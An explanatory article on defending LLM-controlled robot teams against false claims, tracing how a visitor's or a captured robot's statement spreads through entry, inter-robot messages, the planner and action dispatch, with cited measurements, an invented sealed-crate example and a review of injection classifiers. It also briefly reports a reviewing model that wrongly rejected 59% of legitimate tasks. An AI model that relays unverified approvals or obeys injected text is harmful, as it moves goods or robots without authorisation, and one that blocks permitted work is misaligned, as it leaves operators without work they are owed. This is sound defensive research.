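# Where to place defences in robot teams run by language models: entry, messages, planner and action

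## How a message becomes a robot's action

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that share a job, such as moving warehouse stock, searching a building or patrolling a site. Engineers traditionally ran such teams with planning algorithms tuned to one setting. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, for planning, because a model can take an order in everyday language, divide it into tasks and adjust when the situation changes. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys uses from household chores and construction to target tracking.

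The robots in these teams often coordinate in everyday language as well, so what a person says to one robot can make another robot move. Anyone who wants to place a check between the speech and the movement has to know the steps that connect them.

### From text to motion

A basic language model takes in text and produces text (newer ones also take in images), and ordinary software does the rest. That software first describes the robot's situation in words. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, gave each robot's model a prompt with the task and its rules, a history of earlier steps, the current state of the surroundings, the actions open to each robot, what the other robots had said, and the required answer format. The history served as the model's memory. In all four test tasks, planning worked best when the history kept past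 states and actions but left out the old conversation.

The model turns everything in its context into one action and an optional message. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, the main study of false messages in such robot teams, write this as ⟨u, m⟩ = g(x), where g is the model, x is its context, u is the action and m is the message. The action comes from a short list. In their experiments, a robot could move to a position, send a message, switch on its camera, handle cargo or inspect a named object, and each task allowed only some of these.

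A program called a parser then picks the action out of the model's text and sends it to the robot's control software, which works out the wheel or leg movements. Huang and colleagues sent these commands through ROS 2, a standard messaging system for robots. The control software may plan a route around a shelf, but it doesn't decide whether the robot should make the trip.

Most systems check a command before it runs, but that check isn't necessarily a safety measure. Chen and colleagues used a rule-based program that tested whether a plan had the right format and used only available actions. If not, the program returned the error to the model for another try. The available actions included moves that would cause a collision, and the system relied on the model to avoid them, so a dangerous plan in the correct format passed the check.

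Some of the text in the prompt may come from people nearby. They can speak directly to one robot, called the entry robot. Such robots are already on sale. Staff at the manufacturer Unitree told Huang and colleagues that the Go2-Air robot dogs now sold in China run on the language model Qwen3. Amazon announced in June 2026 that workers would be able to direct its next Proteus warehouse robot much as they would talk to a colleague. That version is still in laboratory trials and is due to reach European sites by mid-2027, according to The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026). The existing Proteus moves carts weighing nearly 400 kg. Conversation between robots, by contrast, is still mostly limited to research.

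### Who talks to whom

Chen and colleagues compared four ways to connect the models in a team. Huang and colleagues based their experiments on three of the four, and *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) sorts recent systems into the same centralised, decentralised and hybrid types.

In a peer-to-peer team (DMAS in the papers), every robot has its own model, and the robots take turns discussing what to do. Each model reads what the earlier speakers said in that round. In Chen and colleagues' version, one model ends the discussion by declaring the plan ready and assigning an action to every robot. In Huang and colleagues' version, each robot chooses its own action after reading its messages. In both versions, claims go directly from one robot to another, and a robot that accepts a claim can pass it on.

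A planner-started team (HMAS-1) adds a central model that proposes a first plan, which the robots then discuss among themselves. Messages follow the same route as before, but the receiving robot now reads them alongside a plan it has good reason to trust, and it can mistake a false claim that fits the plan for part of it. Chen and colleagues ran the planner again at every step. If the planner's input includes the robots' reports, a false claim in them can reach the planner too.

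In the planner-in-the-loop team (HMAS-2), robots communicate through a central planner, not directly with each other. The planner assigns the actions, each robot's model checks its own assignment and agrees or objects, and the planner revises until no robot objects. A claim from one robot therefore reaches another as a changed assignment. Closing this channel would be a poor defence because the team needs it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the robots detected a collision that the planner had missed.

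In a single-planner variant (CMAS), one model call decides for all the robots, which have no models of their own. Huang and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it offers no path for a claim to spread from robot to robot. A false statement in the planner's description of the surroundings could still misdirect the whole team at once.

A single planner can be less reliable than one whose robots can answer back. Chen and colleagues ran each type of team 40 times on each of four simulated box-moving tasks, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. The planner-in-the-loop team succeeded in 57.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, compared with 15% to 90% for the single planner, 5% to 67.5% for planner-started teams and 0% to 52.5% for peer-to-peer teams. Today's models would do far better, so the absolute figures are out of date. Letting robots answer back probably still helps, because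 a robot's own model can catch errors in a plan made for many robots at once.

*FireGround* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots work in burning houses, can run with one agent per robot or one agent for the whole team. With one agent per robot, the sending model labels each message urgent, important or useful. An urgent message makes the receiving robot replan immediately, while the robot considers other messages at its next decision. A false message labelled urgent would therefore leave the least time to check it.

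### Instructions and claims

An instruction tells a robot to do something. A claim is a statement about the world or the task that one robot passes on, such as "aisle 4 is clear". A defence needs to check whether the speaker has the right to give an instruction and whether the rules allow the act, whereas for a claim it needs to check whether the statement is true and what supports it.

Huang and colleagues point out that earlier research on attacks against robots mostly concerned instructions. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has some protection against those, but a claim contains no request to refuse. "Aisle 4 is clear" is a harmless sentence, yet a robot that accepts it may drive into aisle 4 without anyone having told it to. An approval such as "This handoff is approved" also has the form of a claim, but it means that someone with authority has already given permission,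 so a robot that believes it may treat the matter as settled.

Claims can also be false without any attacker. In RoCo, a system of robot arms that plan by conversation, Li and colleagues report that wrong object detection was the main limit on real-world performance, because the arms' plans relied on what their cameras had misjudged. Checking claims against evidence may catch such mistakes as well as lies, whereas checking only for malicious wording would miss the mistakes.

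David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. An operator's order, a teammate's report and a passer-by's remark all reach the model as text in the same context.

Security engineers call the resulting weakness the confused deputy problem, an older term that Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) credit to Hardy in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A component with little authority gets a more privileged one to use that privilege on its behalf. In a robot team, a robot may refuse a request from a stranger and then accept the same content when a teammate repeats it as a status update. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the failure to the receiving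 agent, which treats a request from upstream as already authorised; developers generally do not train models to question such requests.

In Huang and colleagues' peer-to-peer teams, an outside claim got past the entry robot and into a teammate's reasoning in more than nine attempts out of ten. Safin and colleagues tested office software agents by planting a forged approval in a document. Even with no other protection in place, the reviewing model let through none of the unsafe tasks, but it became so cautious that it also rejected 59% of the legitimate ones. This was one model in one pipeline, but it shows that a forged approval can block legitimate work even when it fails to get unsafe tasks approved. A defence that only makes robots more cautious may have the same effect.

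### Four points where a check can sit

Huang and colleagues name four places to intervene: entry endorsement, message reuse, planner feedback and action dispatch. These differ in who decides, what the decider can see and how much has already happened.

Entry endorsement is the step at which the entry robot's model decides whether to turn outside content into the robot's own message to the team. The model has the outsider's actual words, and it is the only one in the team with direct evidence that they came from outside. It often cannot test them, because the claim may concern a place the robot cannot see or a decision it took no part in. This is the earliest point in the process, before any other robot has the claim and before anything has moved.

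Message reuse is the step at which another robot believes, repeats, stores or acts on a message it received. The receiving robot's model determines whether this happens, and that robot may be much better placed to check the message, for example because it is standing next to the object in question. But the message now carries a teammate's name. Unless the system keeps provenance, a record of where a claim came from and who passed it on, the receiver can't tell that it came from an outsider. Every relay repeats this step, so the team has several chances to stop a claim, but any robot that receives it may accept it too readily.

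Planner feedback consists of the reports that a central planner reads before it assigns or revises tasks. The planner's model decides how to act on them. It can compare reports from the whole team, which no single robot can do, but it usually has no sensors of its own and depends on what the robots report. Two reports that agree may both originate with the same stranger. An error at this stage can also have wide effects, because one revised plan can redirect many robots.

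In the last step, action dispatch, the system sends a chosen action to a robot's control software. Ordinary program code handles this step, and by default it makes only the kind of format check described above. A builder can add a dispatch gate, which is code outside the language model that allows or refuses each action. The gate receives the exact command, including the robot, action and target, along with any sensor readings or records the builder connects. It does not receive the reasons for the command unless someone passes them along. By this time the false claim may have spread through the whole team, but the robot has not yet moved. David C's advice to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit a system's actions applies most directly here.

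### Outside and inside attackers

An outside attacker can only speak to the entry robot or place text in front of it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could not command an action directly or contact any other robot, so the attack could reach the rest of the team only if the entry robot passed the attacker's claim on. The attacker did not know the robots' coordinates or command formats, but might know roughly how the team was organised from public descriptions or from watching how it responded.

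An inside attacker controls one robot in the team and sends messages in its name, either by breaking into the robot or by impersonating it. This attacker knows the message format and the robot's task, and does not need to persuade the entry robot of anything. In these experiments, neither attacker could alter the models, the control software, the message network or the central planner.

| Team type | Points an outside attacker must pass | Points an inside attacker must pass |
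|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer | Entry endorsement, message reuse, action dispatch | Message reuse, action dispatch |
| Planner-started | As above, plus planner feedback if the claim has to change the central plan | As above, plus planner feedback if the claim has to change the central plan |
| Planner-in-the-loop | Entry endorsement, planner feedback, action dispatch | Planner feedback, action dispatch |

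The table covers attacks meant to make a robot other than the entry robot misbehave. If the entry robot is the target, no teammate has to accept a message, and only the entry robot's own refusal or a dispatch check can stop the attack. If an inside attacker misuses a captured robot, that robot's refusal is gone too, and the dispatch check helps only if it runs somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

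Spending the whole defence budget on the entry robot gives no protection against an inside attacker. Whether that is a poor choice depends on who can reach the robots. In a warehouse, visitors who can speak to a robot are far more common than attackers who have taken one over.

### An invented example: the sealed crate

In this made-up example, a warehouse has three robots and a central planner. The door robot answers visitors at the entrance. Carrier 1 is holding a sealed crate, and Carrier 2 is waiting nearby. Under the site's rules, a sealed crate stays with its carrier until the shift supervisor enters a release in the warehouse records. The planner starts the team's work and reads the robots' latest reports before each new plan, so a claim can pass through all four points (entry, messages, planner and action), none of which has a defence.

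A visitor tells the door robot that the crate has been approved for transfer to Carrier 2, but the supervisor has approved nothing. The door robot has orders to be helpful and to keep the team informed, and it has no access to the release records. In a step called entry endorsement, its model writes to Carrier 1 that the crate is approved for transfer and omits the most useful fact about the claim, which is that it came from a visitor.

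Carrier 1 reads the message. Its camera shows a sealed crate, which would look the same with or without approval. Its model accepts the claim, stores it and reports that the crate is cleared and ready to go. This is message reuse, and it changes the claim slightly. A colleague described the crate as "approved", and now the robot holding it describes it as "cleared".

The planner now has matching reports from the two robots, but it cannot detect that both are based on the same remark at the door. At this stage, called planner feedback, the planner's model writes a new plan that sends Carrier 1 to the handoff area and has Carrier 2 take the crate. The robots discuss the plan briefly and find no fault with it.

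At action dispatch, the parser finds a valid move command for each carrier and a valid cargo command for the transfer. All are on the list of available actions, so the software sends them on and the carriers transfer the crate. A single correction could have undone everything up to that point, but now someone has to find the crate and bring it back.

In a peer-to-peer team, the two carriers would arrange the transfer between themselves, without the planner. In a planner-in-the-loop team, the door robot would report directly to the planner, so no carrier could question the claim before the plan changed. An inside attacker who controlled the door robot would start with the message to Carrier 1 and would not need a visitor.

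In the experiment closest to this story, Huang and colleagues had eight simulated robot dogs match items to carriers and verify both by local inspection before a handoff. They counted a false report or an invalid approval as a violation even when no robot moved. By that standard, the crate team has failed by the time Carrier 1 reports the crate cleared, and a gate that checks only motor commands would have had no command to block.

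## Measuring where false claims get through

Two teams can lose the same number of crates for different reasons. In one, the door robot repeats whatever visitors tell it. In the other, the door robot repeats very little, but the carriers accept anything that reaches them. The first team needs a check at the door, and the second needs one between the robots. A builder who counts only lost crates can't tell which kind of team they have, so they also have to count how many false claims get through each step.

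Huang and colleagues did this for five simulated tasks. Peer-to-peer teams of robot dogs patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital where some areas were off limits to cameras, and escorted hazardous cargo. Both kinds of team with a planner did the other two tasks, a patrol by six dogs and three drones and an item-matching task similar to the crate example. Each team was tested with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, against both an outside attacker and an inside attacker. The researchers ran every test with and without safety rules in the robots' prompts. The rates with safety rules are more relevant because that prompt is closer to what a builder would deploy.

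For each task, the researchers listed in advance the outcomes that would count as violations, which they call unsafe action slots. One slot might be a particular robot leaving its zone, and another a particular robot approving an invalid handoff. They then logged each message's sender and receiver, how many robots the claim had passed through, and what the receiver did.

The outside attacker made a claim to the entry robot and, if the claim got into the team, kept following up until the target violation happened or the permitted tries ran out. The results therefore apply to a persistent attacker, and a visitor who makes one false claim and leaves would presumably succeed less often.

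### Four measures

The entry endorsement rate is a share of attack attempts:

endorsement = (attempts in which the entry robot passes the claim on and another robot takes it up) ÷ (all attempts)

The name is slightly misleading, because the score depends on how teammates respond to a claim as well as on the entry robot's decision. If the entry robot passes a claim along and every teammate ignores it, the attempt scores zero. In a planner-in-the-loop team, a low score could mean that the entry robot was careful or that the planner dropped the claim.

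The activation rate covers what happens next:

activation = (endorsed attempts in which a follow-up leads to an unsafe act or a further relay) ÷ (endorsed attempts that had a follow-up)

A relay is enough to score here, even if no robot does anything forbidden.

Uptake is a share of messages:

uptake = (messages whose receiver uses the claim) ÷ (all judged messages carrying the claim)

A robot counts as using a claim if it believes it, restates it, forwards it or plans with it. A robot scores zero if it rejects the claim, asks for authorisation or only acknowledges the message.

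The action-spread score describes the damage. Each violation gets a severity *v* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, which is the number of robot-to-robot steps the claim took to cause it, with a minimum of 1. Each slot keeps its worst violation:

action spread = (sum over all slots of the highest *v* × *w*) ÷ (number of slots)

The score can exceed 1 because violations are weighted. In the hospital task, a movement violation has weight 1 and a camera violation has weight 2, because the robot has to move into position before it can misuse the camera. With an inside attacker, two robots remain as possible victims, and each can commit both violations. If they do so at full severity, the score is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.5, which is what GPT-3.5-Turbo scored. The score is therefore not the fraction of slots violated, and it is best read alongside the unweighted number of slots violated.

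### Stage rates under the normal prompt

| Team type | Outside attacker: endorsement | Outside attacker: activation | Inside attacker: receipt | Inside attacker: execution or relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | at least 96% |
| Planner-started | 45.5% | 100% on patrol, about 59% on matching | 100% | about 95% or more |
| Planner-in-the-loop | 30.4% | 54.9% | 79.6% | 65.4% |

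The activation rate is measured only on attempts that passed endorsement, so multiplying the first two rates estimates how often an outside claim entered the team and then had some further effect. The product is 0.929 × 1.00, or about 0.93, for peer-to-peer teams and 0.304 × 0.549, or about 0.17, for planner-in-the-loop teams. These figures are approximate because the activation rate excludes attempts that reached their target immediately and so had no follow-up. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues give the planner-in-the-loop activation rate as 47.2%, without explaining the difference. Using that figure would lower the product to about 0.14.

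Uptake doesn't belong in this multiplication because it is measured per message, while the other two rates are measured per attempt, and one attempt can produce many messages. Uptake was 57.5% in peer-to-peer teams (63.8% elsewhere in the same paper), and including it would give about 0.53, wrongly suggesting that about half of the attacks had failed. In every peer-to-peer combination of task and model, every robot in the team had accepted or passed on the false claim by the end. If each message had an independent 57.5% chance of convincing its receiver, three messages would have a 92% chance of doing so.

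Activation, by contrast, overstates the harm. It was 100% in the peer-to-peer teams, but on the warehouse patrol GPT-4o's team violated an average of only 1.6 out of 6 slots under outside attack, so much of what counted as activation must have been talk rather than action.

An inside attacker skips endorsement, so the first thing to measure is how often the other robots receive the false message and respond. They nearly always did, except in planner-in-the-loop teams, where 65.4% of the attacker's messages led to an action or a relay. That figure is a share of all messages sent, so multiplying it by the receipt rate would count receipt twice. The outside attacker's 0.17 is a share of attempts, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of these teams' protection against outsiders comes from a stage that insiders skip.

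Averaged over all the teams, the action-spread score was 0.48 for outside attackers and 0.62 for inside attackers. Inside attackers also reached their widest set of violations sooner, after about 22 rounds compared with 39 for outside attackers. A round is one exchange with the attacker or between robots. But in planner-started teams on the matching task, outside attackers caused the first violation in round 1 with all three models, so a monitor that needs several rounds of conversation before it raises an alarm would have been too late.

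Inside attackers weren't always stronger than outside attackers. When GPT-4o ran the planner-started patrol, the outside attacker scored 0.69 and the inside attacker caused no violations. This may be partly because the score for an outside attack includes violations by the entry robot, while the score for an inside attack excludes the captured robot's own acts.

### Team type or task

The experiment can't establish that a central planner makes a team safer than a peer-to-peer team, because the two kinds of team did different tasks. Either the team type or the task could explain the difference between 0.93 and 0.17.

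The task seems to explain a good part of the difference. Messages take the same route in planner-started and peer-to-peer teams, yet endorsement was about half as common in the planner-started teams. The planner's first plan might account for some of this. But planner-started teams also differed sharply between their two tasks, with an average action spread under outside attack of 0.88 on the patrol and 0.28 on the matching. The patrol score is higher than the peer-to-peer average of about 0.63. A builder who switched from a peer-to-peer design to a planner-started one because of the overall averages could easily end up worse off.

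Only the two planner types did the same tasks. Averaging their action-spread scores over the three models gives a fairer comparison.

| Task | Attacker | Planner-started | Planner-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and ground patrol | Outside | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Drone and ground patrol | Inside | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Item matching | Outside | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Item matching | Inside | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The planner-in-the-loop team did better in all four rows and in 10 of the 12 individual-model comparisons. Both exceptions were inside attacks on GPT-4o, where both team types scored low. This is reasonable evidence that routing claims through a planner reduces their spread, especially when an outsider attacks a patrol. The evidence is weaker for the matching task, where the difference against outsiders was small.

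Each combination seems to have had only about five runs, all in simulation, without sensor noise, network delay or human intervention. The study also used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which were old by the time it appeared, and a newer model could change the rate at any stage.

### What newer models change

There appear to be no stage-by-stage results for robot teams run by 2026 models. In August 2026, the promising research directions listed in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) still included tests of how far and how deep an infection spreads. The evidence on newer models comes from single robots, software agents and slightly older robot teams.

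The closest evidence comes from an earlier paper by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, which tested GPT-5.1 in a peer-to-peer warehouse patrol. The model got a perfect security score when the researchers checked how one robot handled unsafe requests, but its score for spread to other robots in the team was still 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale differs from the one for action spread, so the two scores can't be compared. Across the experiments, forwarded messages triggered 61.5% of 832 unsafe events, and 44% of the events were three or more steps from the attacker. Testing the entry robot alone would have missed most of this.

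Tests in chat are an even poorer guide. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, harmful instructions for a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the requests when they only had to write instructions, but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot through camera images and gripper commands. On the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 such trials. Some models didn't recognise the dangerous object, and others named it without working out what would happen. Of 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came after the task had started. These tests used single robots following direct instructions, so they didn't measure how often false claims get through. But the results mean that the action stage needs testing with the robot's real controls connected, and that a model probably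 won't stop to reconsider a task it has started.

Software agents are easier to trace. Security researchers often divide an attack into stages, called a kill chain. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) found that at least 21 of the 36 studies and incidents they examined crossed four or more of their seven stages. They also warn that attackers skip or merge stages, as an inside attacker does in a robot team. A log designed only for attacks that begin at the entry robot would miss such cases.

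Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique marker in each piece of planted text and searched for it at every stage. In one test, an agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the marker reached the report in eight of eight runs. With GPT-5-mini, it entered the summary in 3 of 20 runs and reached the report in all 3. With two Claude 4.5 models, it never entered the summary in 40 runs. All the protection came from the first agent's writing, the closest step here to entry endorsement, because the second agent stopped nothing that reached it. The attack's final success rate of zero with Claude would have looked the same if the second agent had been blocking the marker, and a builder who saw only that rate might have replaced the first agent with a cheaper model.

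The samples are small, and the weak stage changed when the text arrived by another route. DeepSeek followed none of 24 instructions that were already in its memory, but all 8 that came in a tool's reply. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect in a newer model, GPT-5.4, which followed the same planted instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in the project's code or data files. They also found that agents mostly ignored the instructions that failed and seldom rejected them openly. For a robot team, this means testing a claim through each channel that an outsider can use, such as speech and printed signs. It also means logging silence separately from refusal, because a robot that said nothing may have been busy with something else.

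A robot can also refuse to act on a false claim but still keep it in memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) measured both outcomes in software agents. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 18.3% of trials, but the planted text stayed in memory in 93.3%. In one case the model recognised the text and declined to follow it, but left the user to delete it. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 41.6% and 40.0%. Opus was therefore safer than GPT-5.5 in its actions, but more often left planted text in memory for a later session.

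Studies disagree about how much an attack's success depends on the model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports 1,080 attacks on one software pipeline, in which success varied about four times as much with the kind of attack as with the model, and concludes that the pipeline's structure matters most. That doesn't quite follow, since varying the attack isn't the same as varying the structure. Wang's overall success rates ran from 0% to 53% depending on the model, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. Neither result can safely be applied to a robot team, so a builder who changes the model should measure again.

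### Finding the weak stage in a new team

The test software should first log how each false claim spreads. It should number the claim and record every message that carries it, with the sender, receiver, channel, exact words and original source. For each receiver, it should record whether the message was in the model's prompt and whether the robot used the claim, rejected it, asked for evidence or ignored it. The log should also include the planner's assignments before and after each report, everything the robots stored, every command as it is dispatched, and the false reports and approvals that involve no movement. Wang's markers are an easy way to collect some of this data, but they track only copied text. If a robot changes "approved" to "cleared" when passing on a claim, the marker is lost, so a person or another model has to judge whether the new message makes the same claim.

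Testers also need to run the same tasks without an attack. Wang's study included 256 such runs. Without that baseline, testers will blame the attacker for the robots' own mistakes.

The first rate to compute is the share of runs in which the entry robot passes the claim on, counting only runs in which it received the claim and leaving out what the teammates did. This is the half of Huang and colleagues' endorsement rate that belongs to the entry robot alone. The later rates then follow in order, each as a share of the runs that survived the stage before. Suppose the crate team goes through 100 attacked runs. The door robot passes the claim on in 80, a carrier adopts it in 60 of those, the planner changes the plan in 30 of those, and all 30 end in a forbidden transfer:

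violation rate = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.30

Because every rate is a proportion of runs, the product of the rates is exact. Violations that happened another way, such as the entry robot misbehaving on its own, need a separate count.

Dispatch stops nothing in this example, but that alone doesn't make it the best place for a defence. Halving any one of the four rates would halve the result, so the choice depends on how far a check can lower its stage's rate, what resources it needs and which attackers have to pass it. An inside attacker starts at the second stage. If the later rates stay the same, even a perfect check at entry leaves that attacker with a success rate of 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00, or about 0.38.

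The later stages need a separate test, in which the tester inserts the false claim as a message from a teammate. When the entry robot stops most false claims, few runs are left for testing the rest of the team, and the claims that get through may be unusually persuasive. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Bin Khalid and Min, 2026) takes this approach, starting with a false obstacle report that the team has already accepted. This design suits a study of containment, but it doesn't measure how often a team would accept such a report.

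Another useful measurement is the share of claims that get checked. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) simulated robots that mapped an area together and could use part of a limited budget to re-measure a spot a teammate had reported. Robots run by the small model Qwen3-8B re-measured 72% of one robot's reports, compared with 35% for robots that followed a fixed script. Nobody had told the model how much to check, and its checking rate didn't rise steadily as more neighbours became available to check. The result comes from one small model and ten episodes per team, but it suggests that builders should measure the checking rate rather than assume it.

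| What the measurements show | Where to intervene first |
|---|---|
| The entry robot passes on most outside claims, but teammates seldom adopt an inserted one | Entry endorsement |
| Teammates adopt inserted claims without asking for evidence or looking for themselves | Message reuse |
| Robots refuse a claim but keep it in memory | Message reuse, including the removal of stored claims |
| One unsupported report is enough to change the plan | Planner feedback |
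| Forbidden commands reach the robots by several routes, or also occur without an attack | Action dispatch |
| The violation is a false report or approval and no robot moves | Message reuse or planner feedback, unless the dispatch gate also covers reports and approvals |

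## Entry endorsement: checking what the first robot accepts

Outside content can reach a robot as speech, a typed message or text in a camera image, and what a builder can check depends on the route. A typed message usually comes from an account and speech comes from a person, though the robot may not know who, while a sign on a wall has no sender the robot could identify. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of kitchen robots, also treats task instructions and text read from the surroundings as separate channels. Attackers can also embed instructions in pictures and sound recordings, as Brodt and colleagues point out, so a filter that covers only typed text leaves other routes open.

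A builder has five main options at entry: authenticate the speaker, write safety rules into the robot's prompt, run a classifier over incoming text, mark outside text as data, or limit the messages the robot can create from what it hears.

### Authenticating the speaker

Authentication establishes who is speaking, so that the system can decide what that person may tell the robot to do. The sender of a typed message has already logged in to an account. The robot's software only has to check that account against a list of people who may give instructions, but some software doesn't do this.

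In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, a software agent with working test accounts for email, chat and files. Harmful requests from an unverified member of a group chat succeeded in all 15 cases with each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Requests sent by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. The group-chat attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately, but the software around the model gave every group member's message the same label as a message from the agent's own user. A stronger model would not have fixed this, because the model never received the information about who sent each message.

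Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements for speech to robots. A robot could try to recognise voices, but a recording or an imitation might fool it. A badge reader, or a headset paired with one worker, would link the speech to an account, so it could be handled like a typed message, which is an easier problem.

Authentication identifies the speaker but does not establish whether the statement is true. A supervisor can be mistaken, or can repeat something a visitor said. A robot at the entrance also should not ignore strangers, because answering them is its job. Authentication is useful when it gives different speakers different powers. For example, anyone can ask for a crate, but only the supervisor can approve its release.

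Most signs can't be checked this way. *CHAI* (2025), which used printed signs to misdirect the models behind drones and vehicles, concludes that requiring authentication works only in very constrained settings. For example, a road worker who holds up a sign in front of a self-driving car has a legitimate message but no credentials the car can check.

### Safety rules in the prompt

Rules in the robot's prompt are the easiest defence to add, and they make its model much better at judging unsafe requests. Huang and colleagues tested each robot's model on this with and without rules written for its task. With the rules, the average safety score rose from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100, while the score for ordinary capability barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.9.

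That score poorly predicted what happened when the same models worked in a team and faced an outside attacker. The table gives the average number of forbidden outcomes the attacker caused, out of those possible in the task.

| Team and model | Safety score: without rules, with rules | Forbidden outcomes: without rules, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer warehouse patrol, Qwen3 | 55.0, 98.3 | 5.6 of 6, 5.6 of 6 |
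| Peer-to-peer warehouse patrol, GPT-4o | 100, 100 | 6 of 6, 1.6 of 6 |
| Planner-started drone and ground patrol, Qwen3 | 81.7, 93.3 | 9 of 9, 8.8 of 9 |
| Planner-in-the-loop item matching, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.8, 61.1 | 10.6 of 12, 4.6 of 12 |

In the first row, the rules raised the score by 43 points but prevented no violations. In the second, they prevented most of the violations without changing the score. A builder who tested only the entry robot's refusals would have drawn the wrong conclusion both times.

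The rules also had little effect at the entry itself. With them, the endorsement rate fell from 96.7% to 92.9% in peer-to-peer teams and from 34.1% to 30.4% in planner-in-the-loop teams. Only planner-started teams had a larger drop, from 59.1% to 45.5%. In peer-to-peer teams, uptake of the claim by other robots fell much further, from 88.4% to 57.5%. Every robot had the rules in its prompt, so much of the benefit in these teams seems to have come from teammates that rejected the claim later.

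The reason is that a rule about requests doesn't cover reports. Suppose a robot's prompt forbids it to hand over a sealed crate without approval. If a visitor asks for the crate, the rule applies and the robot should refuse. But an attacker can instead mention that the supervisor has approved the transfer. The rule's condition then appears to be met, and a robot that follows the rule perfectly can still pass the approval on.

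A rule about refusing strangers doesn't help the next robot either, because the message now comes from a robot on its own team. A better rule might forbid the entry robot to report an approval it hasn't found in the warehouse records, but the model still has to follow that rule while a persuasive visitor is talking to it.

### Classifiers for injected instructions

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a model will read, so that the model follows them. An injection classifier is a small model, separate from the robot's own, that scores each piece of incoming text on how closely it resembles such an attack. The software drops any text that scores above a threshold, or asks a person to look at it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

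In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen classifiers on the text that software agents receive from their tools. AgentDojo and τ-bench are sets of agent tasks, and BIPIA is a collection of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions. Some of the results follow. The detection figures assume a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless text.

| Classifier | Harmless text blocked at the default threshold (AgentDojo, τ-bench) | Injections caught at 1% false blocks (AgentDojo, τ-bench, BIPIA) |
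|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0%, 0.7% | 82.2%, 100.0%, 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9%, 0.0% | 73.8%, 90.8%, 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6%, 0.0% | 69.4%, 57.9%, 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5%, 11.0% | 2.1%, 52.7%, 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1%, 66.9% | 0.5%, 10.1%, 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack sentences used on τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard detected these sentences on τ-bench no better than ones it hadn't been trained on. The form of the surrounding text mattered more than the wording of the attack. None of the three test sets contains anything like a remark to a warehouse robot, so even the good results in the table may not carry over. A builder would have to record the robot's real conversations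 and test the detectors on those.

False blocks add up over a job. If a task involves *n* pieces of harmless text and the classifier blocks each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false block is

blocked tasks = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 pieces of text each. With ProtectAI v2's rate of 30.1%, the formula gives 71%, close to Liu's finding that ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of tasks. Even at the 1% rate that researchers treat as strict, a robot that hears 50 harmless remarks per shift would have at least one falsely blocked in about 40% of shifts. The texts PIGuard blocked included a two-word confirmation that a password had been updated.

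Small tests can hide a classifier's weaknesses. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), a ProtectAI classifier missed one of 15 injections and blocked none of 20 harmless texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested ProtectAI v2 on a far larger collection, and it caught 8% of the injections planted in other material. A Deepset classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

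An ordinary language model can do the classifier's job if it is given the user's request and the incoming text and asked whether the text is trying to change the task. Liu's two judges of this type caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent tasks. Results depend on how the prompt is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a judge tested with four versions of its prompt caught from 11% to 93% of planted injections, with false blocks ranging from 1.4% to 18.9%. A judge also adds a full model call for each message, which typically takes at least half a second, whereas the small classifiers need far less computing.

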